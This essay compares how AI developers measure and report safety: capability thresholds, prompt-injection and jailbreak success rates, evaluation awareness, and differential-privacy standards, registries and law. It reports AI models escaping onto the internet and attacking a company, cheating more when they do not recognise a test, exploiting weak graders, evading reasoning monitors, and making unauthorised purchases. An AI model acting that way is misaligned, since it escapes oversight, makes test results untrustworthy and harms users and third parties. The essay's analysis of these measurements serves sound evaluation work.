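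The reverse calculation fails too. If Anthropic's progress has doubled, its researchers may be working about ten times as fast, but we can't calculate from that what share of two-to-four-hour tasks its agents can complete. Anthropic's announcement also rests partly on a forecast, whereas OpenAI's figure covers a single past month.

Theorems link many of the definitions of differential privacy. For instance, converting a zCDP guarantee to approximate DP may overstate the privacy loss but never understates it. The companies' safety thresholds, by contrast, are linked only by judgement. The formula for research speed has no such proof. Someone who thought experiments mattered more than labour would replace the square root with a smaller power and get a different answer, and no theorem could show which of the two was safe to use.

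Applying a single framework also requires much judgement. In July 2026, after an OpenAI model escaped onto the internet and attacked another company, Fortune (2026) asked outside experts whether it had reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if it had not, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe attack. OpenAI was treating its newest model as High. About later results, OpenAI wrote that it could not "rule out" Critical cyber capabilities, a conclusion it based on both tests and expert assessments.

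In an earlier risk report, from February 2026, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, partly on the basis of a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, but found the report itself inadequate to establish it. The survey was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

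### Time horizon as a common scale

METR's time horizon is perhaps the best candidate for a shared measure. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. One organisation can apply this test to models from every developer, regardless of how their frameworks define thresholds.

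In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), METR reports that time horizons on its mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

OpenAI's 46% is also a success rate for tasks of a known length. Expressed as a time horizon, it would be slightly less than two to four hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure for the best public models. The most likely explanation is that the tasks differ. METR's tasks have answers that can be checked, while OpenAI's came from its researchers' everyday work and may depend on unstated goals or on systems that an agent doesn't know well. Two developers' results are therefore comparable only if they use the same tasks, even if both report them in hours.

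A time horizon also describes a model rather than a company, and two companies with equally capable models could progress at very different speeds if one had far more computing power for experiments. Time horizons for public models can miss stronger models that a company uses internally, which are the most likely to accelerate its research. None of the three companies defines its AI research threshold as a time horizon, so someone would still have to decide how many hours correspond to doubled progress or to a good research assistant.

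### Help with biological weapons

The thresholds for biological misuse are more alike. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are all concerned about models that could help people without great expertise or resources to cause mass casualties, but they draw the line in different places:

| Developer | Who gets the help | What the model helps them do | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training, such as a science degree | Make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and deploy it, with potential for catastrophic damage | Not stated |
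| OpenAI, High | People with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale; also covers radiological and nuclear weapons | Not stated |

A model that could help a science graduate make a known biological agent, but not spread it, could reach OpenAI's High level without meeting Anthropic's threshold. OpenAI's 2021 baseline also matters, because a model's help looks greater when compared with the tools available then than with those of 2026.

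The thresholds for more advanced threats differ more. Anthropic's threshold covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model meets it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the few hundred leading specialists it would otherwise need. Anthropic compares this with what the team could do using only the best AI models of 2023. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can help experts develop new threats, or if it can produce a regulated threat from start to finish without human involvement. A model that could make only known agents this way could therefore be Critical at OpenAI but remain below Anthropic's threshold for new weapons.

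Readers can still compare these claims more easily than the ones about AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI respond to the lower threshold with similar protections, including tighter security and safeguards that stop users from getting dangerous help. OpenAI also had two outside organisations, SecureBio and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test GPT-5.5 for biological risks. Such testers can examine several developers' models in the same way, though their attack success rates (the share of attempts that get a model to do what it should refuse) have their own problems.

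### Whether the thresholds need to match

METR's comparison of the twelve policies found many common elements, including capability thresholds, security for model weights, protections at release and conditions for halting development. But two policies can share all these elements and still set their thresholds at different levels. The comparison also covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic rewrote in February 2026. The new version relies less on lists of required controls, which Anthropic had found "overly rigid", and more on whether a developer can make a strong argument that its systems are safe.

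Companies have good reasons to set different thresholds. OpenAI knows how its own researchers worked in 2024, so it can judge an improvement over that baseline more easily than a general measure of AI progress. Nobody yet knows the best definition. Anthropic added its first AI research threshold in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025 and has revised it several times since. If every company had adopted the 2024 version, they might all now be using a worse definition. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that companies can also improve each other's safety practices, because good practices attract staff and competitors then copy them.

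These arguments work well as long as each company uses its threshold only to manage its own models. But the companies also base some safety decisions on what their rivals do. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a "highly capable" model can show that it has contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic promises to match those competitors' protections and to delay development if necessary.

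Anthropic calls a model "highly capable" if it has crossed Anthropic's own AI research threshold. To apply this promise to OpenAI, Anthropic would have to determine whether OpenAI's models meet a definition that OpenAI doesn't use, probably without the kind of internal data that METR needed at Anthropic. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether such a commitment applies. It also acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment, and it would prefer outside bodies to judge all the leading developers.

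Such a body could apply a single definition to every company while each kept its own thresholds for internal use. METR's assessment is a possible model, but it covers only Anthropic. To find out at which company AI has accelerated research the most, METR would need similar access to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and would have to use the same index and baseline for all three.

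## Can safety test results from different developers be compared?

AI developers also publish measured rates, usually in a system card, their report on a new model. Besides attack success rates, they report refusal rates (the share of harmful requests a model turns down) and how often a model misbehaves without an attacker, for example by evading a restriction or lying about its work.

Such rates can be compared only if the testers used the same prompts, equally skilled attackers, the same number of attempts, the same grader and the same model settings, and had the same safeguards outside the model switched on or off. Otherwise, a rate of 2% may not mean a model is safer than one with a rate of 8%, even though rates look easier to compare than capability thresholds.

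Changing only the task can greatly change how often an attack succeeds. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent will read. Anthropic's published success rates for such attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, as listed by the technology news site VentureBeat, range from 0% to 78.6% depending on where the agent was working. The attacker's effort matters as much. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported that the strongest existing attack hijacked an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 11% of the time. New attacks that its testers developed for that model worked 81% of the time.

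The grader, often another language model, determines which responses count as harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that its scores are generally not comparable with those in earlier cards because the company's policies, graders and datasets keep changing. So even a single developer's results may not be comparable over time.

Test settings also differ. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates*, the company runs its safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which most users get, and its capability tests at the highest. But it reports many of GPT-6 Astra's alignment results at maximum reasoning effort. Instructions can also change the gap between two models. In simulated office work, GPT-5.6 Sol caused harm such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks in 18.8% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 3.4%. When OpenAI gave both models a policy on when to ask for the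 user's approval, the rates were 8.0% and 3.0%, so Sol's rate fell from more than five times Astra's to less than three times.

### From one attempt to a hundred

If each attack has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker therefore succeeds at least once with a probability of 63%. For a success rate p and n attempts, the formula is

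1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Real attempts are not independent. The security company Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 with strong prompt injections, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the results after 1, 10 and 100 attempts:

| Attempts | Measured success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

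The most likely reason for the shortfall is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks always succeed in one scenario out of 100 and never succeed in the other 99. The average success rate is 1% after one attempt and 1% after 100. If instead attacks have a 10% chance of succeeding per attempt in a tenth of the scenarios and no chance in the rest, the average starts at 1% and levels off at 10%. In both cases, most of the later attempts are made on scenarios where an attack has already succeeded or never will.

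An attacker who learns from failure can succeed more often than the formula predicts. Someone with 100 keys, one of which opens a lock, has a 1% chance with any given key but is certain to open the lock by trying them all. A 1% success rate per attempt is therefore compatible with anything from a 1% to a 100% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

Privacy losses also accumulate with repeated use, but composition theorems limit the total, even if the analyst chooses each analysis after seeing the earlier results. A similar theorem applies to attacks. If no attempt has more than a 1% chance of success, whatever the attacker has learned so far, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts will succeed is at most about 63%. The keys don't meet this condition, because the last one is certain to work once the other 99 have failed.

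The designer of a DP mechanism can prove the starting figure, the limit for each step, from the amount of noise the mechanism adds. Nobody can yet prove such a limit for a large language model, and a test measures only the average success of the attacks the testers tried.

The formula also can't be used to compare results for different numbers of attempts. For Opus 4.5, working backwards from 63% after 100 attempts gives about 1% per attempt, but the measured rate was 4.7%. With this conversion, a developer who published only the 100-attempt result would seem to have a much safer model than one who published only the single-attempt result.

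### One test of hidden instructions

Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect prompt injection (IPI) is probably the closest thing to a shared test in recent system cards. Its attacks come from public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who include staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes, describe one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if it made the agent do something harmful and concealed this from the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

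Opus 4.5 has a single-attempt attack success rate of 0.5% in the competition and 4.7% in the earlier benchmark, though Gray Swan ran both. The rates differ because the competition counted all participants' failed attacks, while the benchmark used attacks already known to be strong.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published newer results for 15 attempts. The figures for Claude come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, which reports on Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and those for GPT from OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra:

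| Model | Success rate within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 8.5% |

OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled against 1,810 attacks from competitions in early 2026, covering coding, computer use and other tools. A reader would have to confirm that Anthropic's test used the same attacks and equivalent safeguards before concluding that Astra is four times as easy to attack as Opus 5. Claude's lead seems fairly credible, since even the older Opus 4.8 did better than Astra, but the size of the lead is much less certain.

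The age of the attacks also complicates comparisons. OpenAI says its older models do badly on its fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's refusals) partly because the prompts were designed to break those models. A fixed set of injections may likewise make newer models look more robust than they are. Anthropic reported in September that Mythos 5.1 was its most robust model so far on the external IPI benchmark, but a new competition could produce a different result.

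OpenAI's own test of indirect prompt injection shows a larger improvement for Astra than Gray Swan's benchmark does. In OpenAI's test, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so successful attacks fell by a factor of 18, compared with a factor of three on Gray Swan's benchmark. If attempts were independent, OpenAI's figures would imply that attacks succeed within 15 attempts 44% of the time against Sol and 3% of the time against Astra, whereas Gray Swan measured 27% and 8.5%. One possible reason for the larger gain is that OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, to train Astra as well as to test it.

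Google has published less. VentureBeat reports that the launch materials for Gemini 3 describe stronger resistance to prompt injection but give no attack success rate, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for its approach to evaluation. Yet Google DeepMind (2025) had recommended testing with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker changes tactics in response to the defences. Readers had to rely on Gray Swan's comparison with Opus 4.5 for a Gemini 3 Pro figure. The Decoder reports that attack success rates in that comparison were as high as 92% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1.

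Comparing figures from different tests can be badly misleading. VentureBeat gives the example of an OpenAI robustness score of 0.963 and an Anthropic attack success rate of 31.5%. Subtracting the first from one gives 3.7%, which makes OpenAI's model look more than eight times as safe. But OpenAI used known attacks in a single setting, while Anthropic used an adaptive attacker in 129 browser environments and measured the success rate before its safeguards took effect. With Opus 5 running in Anthropic's own software, the success rate across 129 browser scenarios was zero. If the scenarios were a random sample with one trial each, the true rate could still be as high as 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

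### When one tester examines several developers' models

In mid-2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, and both published their findings that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards outside its models to allow the tests.

OpenAI asked Claude models and its own o3 and o4-mini factual questions that tend to draw out false answers. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. Which developer's models scored better would depend on whether the scoring penalised refusals or errors more heavily. OpenAI's models did better on its jailbreak tests, but its staff read the responses and found that mistakes by the automatic grader explained much of the difference.

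Anthropic put the models in simulated situations where they could misbehave. It found that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with misuse. These results are more credible than a company's praise for its own product, since each company published some findings that favoured its competitor. Still, neither set of tests was neutral, because each company had developed its tests by working with its own models.

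Government institutes can apply one test to many developers. In September 2025 CAISI compared models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with American ones. Under a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. A gap that large is unlikely to come from the grader. But CAISI belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which promotes American AI, so it would be valuable for another country's institute to repeat the comparison.

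An international network of AI safety institutes has tried to agree on testing methods. In a 2025 exercise led by Singapore, the institutes tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B in ten languages, using more than 6,000 translated prompts on subjects such as crime, privacy and jailbreaks. People and a language model graded the responses. Protections tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and the institutes concluded that people still needed to check the automatic grades. Two developers' refusal rates may therefore differ simply because one tested in more languages.

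AILuminate, a benchmark that the industry consortium MLCommons released in December 2024, fixes most of the conditions in advance. It has 24,000 prompts in 12 categories of harm, including violent crime, self-harm and hate. MLCommons gives developers half of them for practice and keeps the other half secret so nobody can train a model on the official test. Grading models then count the responses that violate a common policy.

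The grade depends mainly on how this count compares with that of a reference system built from small, openly available models:

| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of all responses |
| Very good | Less than half as many as the reference |
| Good | Between half and one and a half times as many |
| Fair | Between one and a half and three times as many |
| Poor | More than three times as many |

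In the first round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet received a grade of "very good", and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro received "good". These grades can be compared across models, unlike the figures in the system cards, but they are coarse, since one "good" model can produce almost three times as many violations as another. The prompts were also single messages without jailbreaks. When MLCommons added jailbreaks in a trial version in October 2025, the safety scores of 39 text models fell by about 20 percentage points on average. A grade for ordinary requests is therefore weak evidence of how well a model resists a determined attacker.

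### What a benchmark's name refers to

Even when two models are given the same test, it may measure something other than what its name suggests. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half were meant to measure something that has no clear, agreed definition, such as "reasoning" or "harmlessness". Two tests of "harmlessness" may therefore have as little in common as two "user-level" privacy guarantees with different units.

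They also found that 27% of the benchmarks relied on convenience samples, such as questions from an existing exam. If the exam bans calculators, its questions will use numbers that are easy to work with, and a model that does well on them may still fail with harder ones. A safety test made of prompts that happen to be available online could have the same weakness.

Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Leaving these out matters most when the differences are small. If one model refuses 98% of 200 harmful prompts and another refuses 97%, the difference is two prompts, which could easily be chance. Bean and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers define what they want to measure, choose tasks that represent it and report uncertainty. This would make a shared test more informative, though it wouldn't settle which definition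 of harmlessness is right.

### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a DP training run, which adds the same noise whether or not anyone audits it, a language model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Identical prompts can therefore give misleading results. Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when Anthropic was testing it, which researchers call evaluation awareness.

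According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 17, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and had similar results on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz argues that the similar scores are a bad sign, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. This is plausible, but it assumes that models behave better when they recognise a test. Awareness might instead make no difference, or make behaviour worse if the model treats the test as a game without consequences.

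An informal experiment by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, measured the effect directly. The task offered an obvious opportunity to cheat, and some prompts began with an extra line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark:

| Model | Cheating rate without the line | Cheating rate with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

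Without the line, Fable 5.2 cheated 40% less often than its predecessor, and with the line it cheated 87% less often. A developer could truthfully publish either figure as the improvement. The same post reports that Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Claude Opus 5.5 on a wider set of trap tasks, but it seemed to overclaim and exploit weak graders about as much. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single task for the main comparison, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

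cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether evaluation awareness made Claude Mythos 5.2 behave better or worse, or by how much. The post discusses an audit of the model's internal workings, in which investigators found signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%.

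That missing estimate could change any conclusion about safety. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 of 1,000 test transcripts, and awareness of being tested influenced its choices in 430 of the others. Without that awareness, its rate of misbehaviour could be anywhere from 1%, if it would still have behaved well in all 430, to 44%, if it would have misbehaved in all of them. The higher figure is very unlikely, but the test results alone can't rule it out. When two developers' models differ in how well they recognise tests, a lower measured rate may reflect better behaviour or better recognition.

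Testers may also miss some cases in which a model is aware of being graded or monitored. In September, OpenAI revised its card for GPT-6 Astra to stress that the count includes only cases in which the model's written reasoning mentions grading or monitoring. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of that reasoning in some tests, so the count for the newer model may be less complete.

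Developers can reduce the problem by making tests more like ordinary work. OpenAI simulated how GPT-6 Astra would have handled more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol on matched tasks. Real tasks are probably harder to recognise as a test than invented ones. But these tasks come from OpenAI's internal work, so Anthropic and Google can't run the same test on their own models unless OpenAI shares them.

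## What could standards, registries and laws fix?

A standard can do four things. It can define terms, so that "user-level" means the same thing in every announcement. It can list what developers must disclose. It can prescribe how to measure, for instance by naming the δ at which everyone calculates ε. And it can set a limit, such as a maximum ε or a level of model ability at which a developer has to stop.

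Disclosing what a guarantee covers, measuring it consistently and setting an acceptable level are separate jobs. A disclosure rule would show readers that, of the two developers who announce ε = 2, one protects all of a person's data and the other protects single emails. A measurement rule would have both calculate a guarantee for the same unit, so readers could rank the two claims. An agreed level would be needed only to decide whether ε = 2 is good enough.

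### NIST's pyramid and its hazards

NIST's guidelines are the nearest thing to an official vocabulary for DP. NIST wrote them to carry out part of a presidential order on AI from October 2023. In the draft, Near and Darais arrange the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid, where each layer depends on the ones below it:

- The top contains ε, the other privacy parameters and the unit of privacy.
- The middle contains the algorithms, the correctness of the software, and the accuracy and bias of the results.
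- The bottom contains security, access to the raw data, assumptions about whom to trust, and the risks of collecting the data at all.

They also list "privacy hazards", which are common mistakes at each layer. Near and Darais kept both the pyramid and the hazards in the final version.

Even a small ε can give little protection if the unit of privacy is too small. Suppose a coffee stand sells 632 pumpkin spice lattes in a month, and a single customer buys 610. An attacker who knows everyone else's purchases wants to find out whether this customer bought fewer than 30 or more than 200. If the unit is one sale, the two possibilities differ by at least 172 units. With ε = 0.1 per sale, the group privacy formula gives ε = 17.2 for that difference, which is almost no protection. If the unit is one customer, the stated ε applies to all of the customer's purchases together.

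Near and Darais therefore recommend protecting all the data from one person as the default. They warn that limits that reset every day can be much weaker, because they hide what someone did on one day but not what the person does every day. With taxi records, protecting each trip separately can still expose where a passenger lives.

The draft's chapter on the guarantee is less precise about the neighbouring rule. It describes neighbours as datasets that differ in one individual's data. One example uses add-or-remove, comparing a world with and without a person's data. Another uses substitution, comparing the same customer buying two different numbers of lattes. For DP-SGD, the same noise can give ε = 4.4 under the first rule and ε = 10 under the second, so a standard would need to define neighbours more strictly.

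The draft's advice on parameters is more specific. It recommends that anyone converting a zCDP or Gaussian DP guarantee to approximate DP usually use δ = 10⁻⁵ and also publish the original parameter. In its example, ρ = 0.1 becomes ε = 1.45 at δ = 10⁻² but ε = 4.39 at δ = 10⁻²⁰. A developer could make the same mechanism look more private, with an ε about a third as large, by choosing the larger δ. VaultGemma, the Gboard models and the 2020 census all used a δ of about 10⁻¹⁰, so adopting the convention would change some prominent published figures.

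Near and Darais also warn that guarantees with different units "are not directly comparable". The warning is right when the guarantee with the larger unit also has the larger ε, but it is too strong for their own example, in which both guarantees have ε = 2.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ and one protects a user while the other protects an event. Any two datasets that differ in one event from a user also differ only in that user's data, so the user-level guarantee implies the event-level one. Readers can therefore rank the pair, as the draft does in the accompanying text.

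Organisations also take a risk when they write their own DP software. NIST recommends well-tested libraries instead, which is sensible but not sufficient, since researchers found 13 privacy violations when they checked 12 open-source libraries.

The draft describes the guidelines as a first step towards a standard. A full standard would prescribe parameter settings or other solutions for every hazard. Organisations could then certify systems that met it, which would help people who can't judge the details themselves. But the final guidelines don't set a general maximum for ε. Gary Howarth, who worked on them, said in NIST's announcement that DP has "many gray areas" and that there is no simple answer for balancing privacy with usefulness.

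International standards also concentrate on vocabulary. ISO/IEC 20889 (2018) names and classifies techniques, including differential privacy, for removing identities from data. ISO/IEC 27559 (2022) describes how an organisation should manage the risk of re-identification. Two developers could follow both standards and still choose different privacy units and very different values of ε.

### What experts would put on a privacy label

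Food labels list the same nutrients in the same order on every package. For *We Need a Standard*, Dibia, Lu and colleagues asked 12 experts what a similar label for DP should contain. They interviewed the experts between May and August 2024. The group came from ten organisations and included people who had played key roles in government and industry deployments. Their answers fell into nine categories:

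| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Privacy parameters | ε, δ or ρ |
| Unit of privacy | A person, a device or a record |
| Utility information | The typical error in a published figure |
| Mechanism | Laplace or Gaussian noise |
| Algorithm settings | The clipping length and batch size in DP-SGD |
| Deployment model | Whether noise is added on the device or centrally |
| Empirical privacy metrics | The results of test attacks |
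| Meaning of the guarantee | Limits on an attacker's two kinds of error |
| Other | The software used, or the purpose of the release |

The experts agreed that ε, δ and the unit of privacy were essential. Seven said discussions of DP often overlook the unit. One thought a label would force companies that advertise "user-level" protection to admit that by "user" they mean a device. Dibia and colleagues mention a dataset whose publishers had to clarify their description of the unit because it had led DP researchers to think the guarantee was weaker than it was.

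None of the nine categories is specifically for the neighbouring rule. A label with all nine could therefore still leave readers unsure whether an ε was calculated under add-or-remove or substitution, unless the entry for the privacy unit stated the rule.

Ten of the experts liked a two-layer label, with a simple layer for the public and a technical one for specialists. One suggested putting the label in Hugging Face model cards. Such a label would help with VaultGemma's card, which omits the unit and the neighbouring rule.

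These results come from a small group that the researchers recruited through their professional network, a DP mailing list and personal recommendations. People who work on DP may be more enthusiastic about publishing its parameters than the companies that would have to do so.

### Disagreement about acceptable levels

The same experts disagreed about which values of ε are normal, with suggestions ranging from 0.001 to 20. Five considered values up to 4 common or ideal. One said that anything above 10 is "basically no privacy", while another would accept up to 20 for complex data. For an attacker with a 5% false positive rate, the highest possible true positive rate rises from 14% at ε = 1 to 98% at ε = 4.

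The suggestions for δ are even further apart. One expert proposed 1/√n for a dataset of n people, and another 1/(n · log n). For a million people, the first formula gives one in 1,000 and the second roughly one in 10 million. A mechanism that published each person's full record with a probability of one in 1,000 would meet the first limit, with ε = 0, and would expose about 1,000 people every time it ran. Dwork and Roth's warning about values around 1/n would rule out 1/√n, which is 1,000 times as large in this example.

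Experts outside this group have had similar trouble. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) questions whether any ε above zero has a clear privacy interpretation. It also warns that organisations could use the DP label to suggest a theoretical guarantee when ε is too large to provide one. The first point seems too pessimistic, because the limits on an attacker's success have a clear meaning at ε = 1. But the second is a good reason to doubt any standard that certified a product as "differentially private" without setting a maximum ε.

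Privacy law hasn't set a value for the privacy parameter either. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) describes a study that turned the requirements of a US education privacy law into a cautious mathematical model and proved that DP satisfies it. The proof doesn't establish how a school should set the parameter, so it can show that DP is the right kind of protection but not that a particular deployment provides enough of it.

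### From an Epsilon Registry to public databases

If experts can't agree on a level in advance, good practice might still emerge from experience. In 2019, Cynthia Dwork, Nitin Kohli and Deirdre Mulligan proposed an "Epsilon Registry", a public collection of the choices organisations had made when using DP. They hoped practitioners would learn from each other and make better choices.

Desfontaines' *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, which dates from 2021, is an informal registry. Its main part includes only projects that have published their privacy parameters and privacy unit. Projects that claim to use DP without publishing these details go at the end. Apple's description of its emoji and email systems would not meet this simple disclosure rule.

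In September 2025, the company Oblivious and OpenDP, a Harvard project that develops open-source DP software, launched a larger registry. OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025) reports that NIST had proposed to host it. According to Harvard's engineering school (SEAS), Apple, Microsoft and South Korea's national statistics office have reported their own deployments.

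Nanayakkara and colleagues propose three levels of disclosure for such a registry:

| Tier | What an entry must add |
|---|---|
| 1 | Basic facts, such as the organisation, the product and its intended use |
| 2 | The type of DP, the parameters, the unit and where noise is added |
| 3 | The exact neighbouring rule, trust assumptions, unprotected figures and how losses add up |

The tiers make it easier to take part, but they limit what readers can compare. A Tier 1 entry need not contain an ε. Two Tier 2 entries can list the same ε, δ and unit even if one uses add-or-remove and the other uses substitution. Only Tier 3 entries contain all five parts of a complete claim.

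Coverage is also incomplete. Nanayakkara and colleagues included 21 deployments in their research version, while a separate survey they cite found at least 42 in papers and blog posts. The details in the research version came from public documents, so it lacks anything the organisations left out of them. The 16 practitioners who tried this version were enthusiastic but worried about the effort and risk of making their choices public, and about the quality of entries.

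*A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025), the draft proposal for the NIST version, would have editors review submissions. They could catch a missing unit or an impossible combination of parameters, but probably not a program that shuffles its data when the published ε assumes random sampling, because that mistake is in the code.

They expect the registry to help regulators as well as practitioners. A regulator who saw that several similar products protected all of each user's data could ask why a new one protected only single events. Companies might also improve their protections to avoid looking bad in a comparison.

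A registry could also encourage weak guarantees. Altman and colleagues write that the few published examples are already becoming "de facto benchmarks" for engineers. If most entries have an ε of around 10, a developer can defend ε = 10 as normal even though it rules out very little. Someone still has to judge whether the practices recorded in a registry protect privacy well enough.

### When a government bans the method

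In June 2026 the US government intervened more forcefully. The U.S. Department of Commerce's order *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) forbids the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) from protecting their published statistics by adding random values. The agencies must prefer "coarsening", which means publishing less detail, for instance by rounding numbers or grouping ages into ranges. They may withhold figures only as a last resort.

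The department's stated primary objective is to provide "accurate and objective information". It also commits to balancing accuracy, confidentiality, objectivity and relevance, and declares any added noise inconsistent with its policies. The order gives no technical argument that noise balances these goals less well than rounding does. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) adds that the noise had led to concerns about less accurate and less trustworthy statistics. The bureau interprets the ban as also covering record swapping and synthetic data.

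Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, and other researchers object that the order will lead to less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both. Dwork (2026) explains in *An American privacy emergency* that coarsening and withholding work well for most national totals but fail for detailed local data. If a small county has two breweries and the government publishes their combined number of employees, each owner can subtract their own staff and learn how many people the other employs.

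Broader categories don't always solve this. In another of Dwork's examples, a town has one brewery and one bottling company, so the government publishes only the total number of employees at "beer-related" businesses. If the total is 65 and the brewery, a publicly owned company, has reported 40 employees, the bottling company must have 25.

Rounding has a similar weakness. If a table rounds counts to the nearest ten and an attacker already knows of 14 people in a category, a published figure of 20 reveals at least one more. Rounding uses no randomness, so it can't satisfy DP.

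Rounding isn't necessarily more accurate either. Rounding a count to the nearest ten produces an average error of about 2.5, compared with 1 for Laplace noise at ε = 1. DP's error would be larger in a census, which publishes a vast number of figures from the same data, so each gets only a small share of the total ε. Rounding is also never off by more than 5, while noise is occasionally much larger. The order would be easier to defend if the department had published this kind of comparison for real tables.

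The agencies' statements give some support to both sides. BEA had been "poised" to adopt noise but now expects aggregation and rounding to let it publish more data while protecting companies. The U.S. Census Bureau acknowledges that the permitted methods can reduce the amount and detail of data, especially for small areas and groups. APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products” (DAO 216-26)* (2026), by an association of public data users, reports an indefinite delay to the American Community Survey, one of the bureau's main sources of local data.

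Dwork and the other signatories also argue that the department bypassed legally required procedures and acted out of political interest. They point to a group founded by the president's budget director, which complained that DP would make it impossible to determine individuals' citizenship status from the census. The order doesn't mention citizenship, and it leaves in force the confidentiality laws that forbid the bureau to publish data that identifies anyone.

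How much accuracy to give up for privacy is a political choice that a government can reasonably make, but whether a rounded table protects the people in it is a technical question. The Data Foundation recommends keeping the two separate, and the order mixes them by choosing a method without setting an acceptable level of risk. The order covers only new products, so the 2020 census keeps its published guarantee. If the order stays in force, the 2030 census will have no ε to compare with the 2020 census's.

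### What the AI safety laws require

Laws on AI safety have mostly let companies set their own standards. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the law doesn't set those thresholds.

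SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, in ways the law lists, such as through a biological weapon or a model that escapes its developer's control. This gives companies a shared definition of the harm they should prevent. But the law doesn't specify how capable a model must be before that harm becomes likely, and the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ on this.

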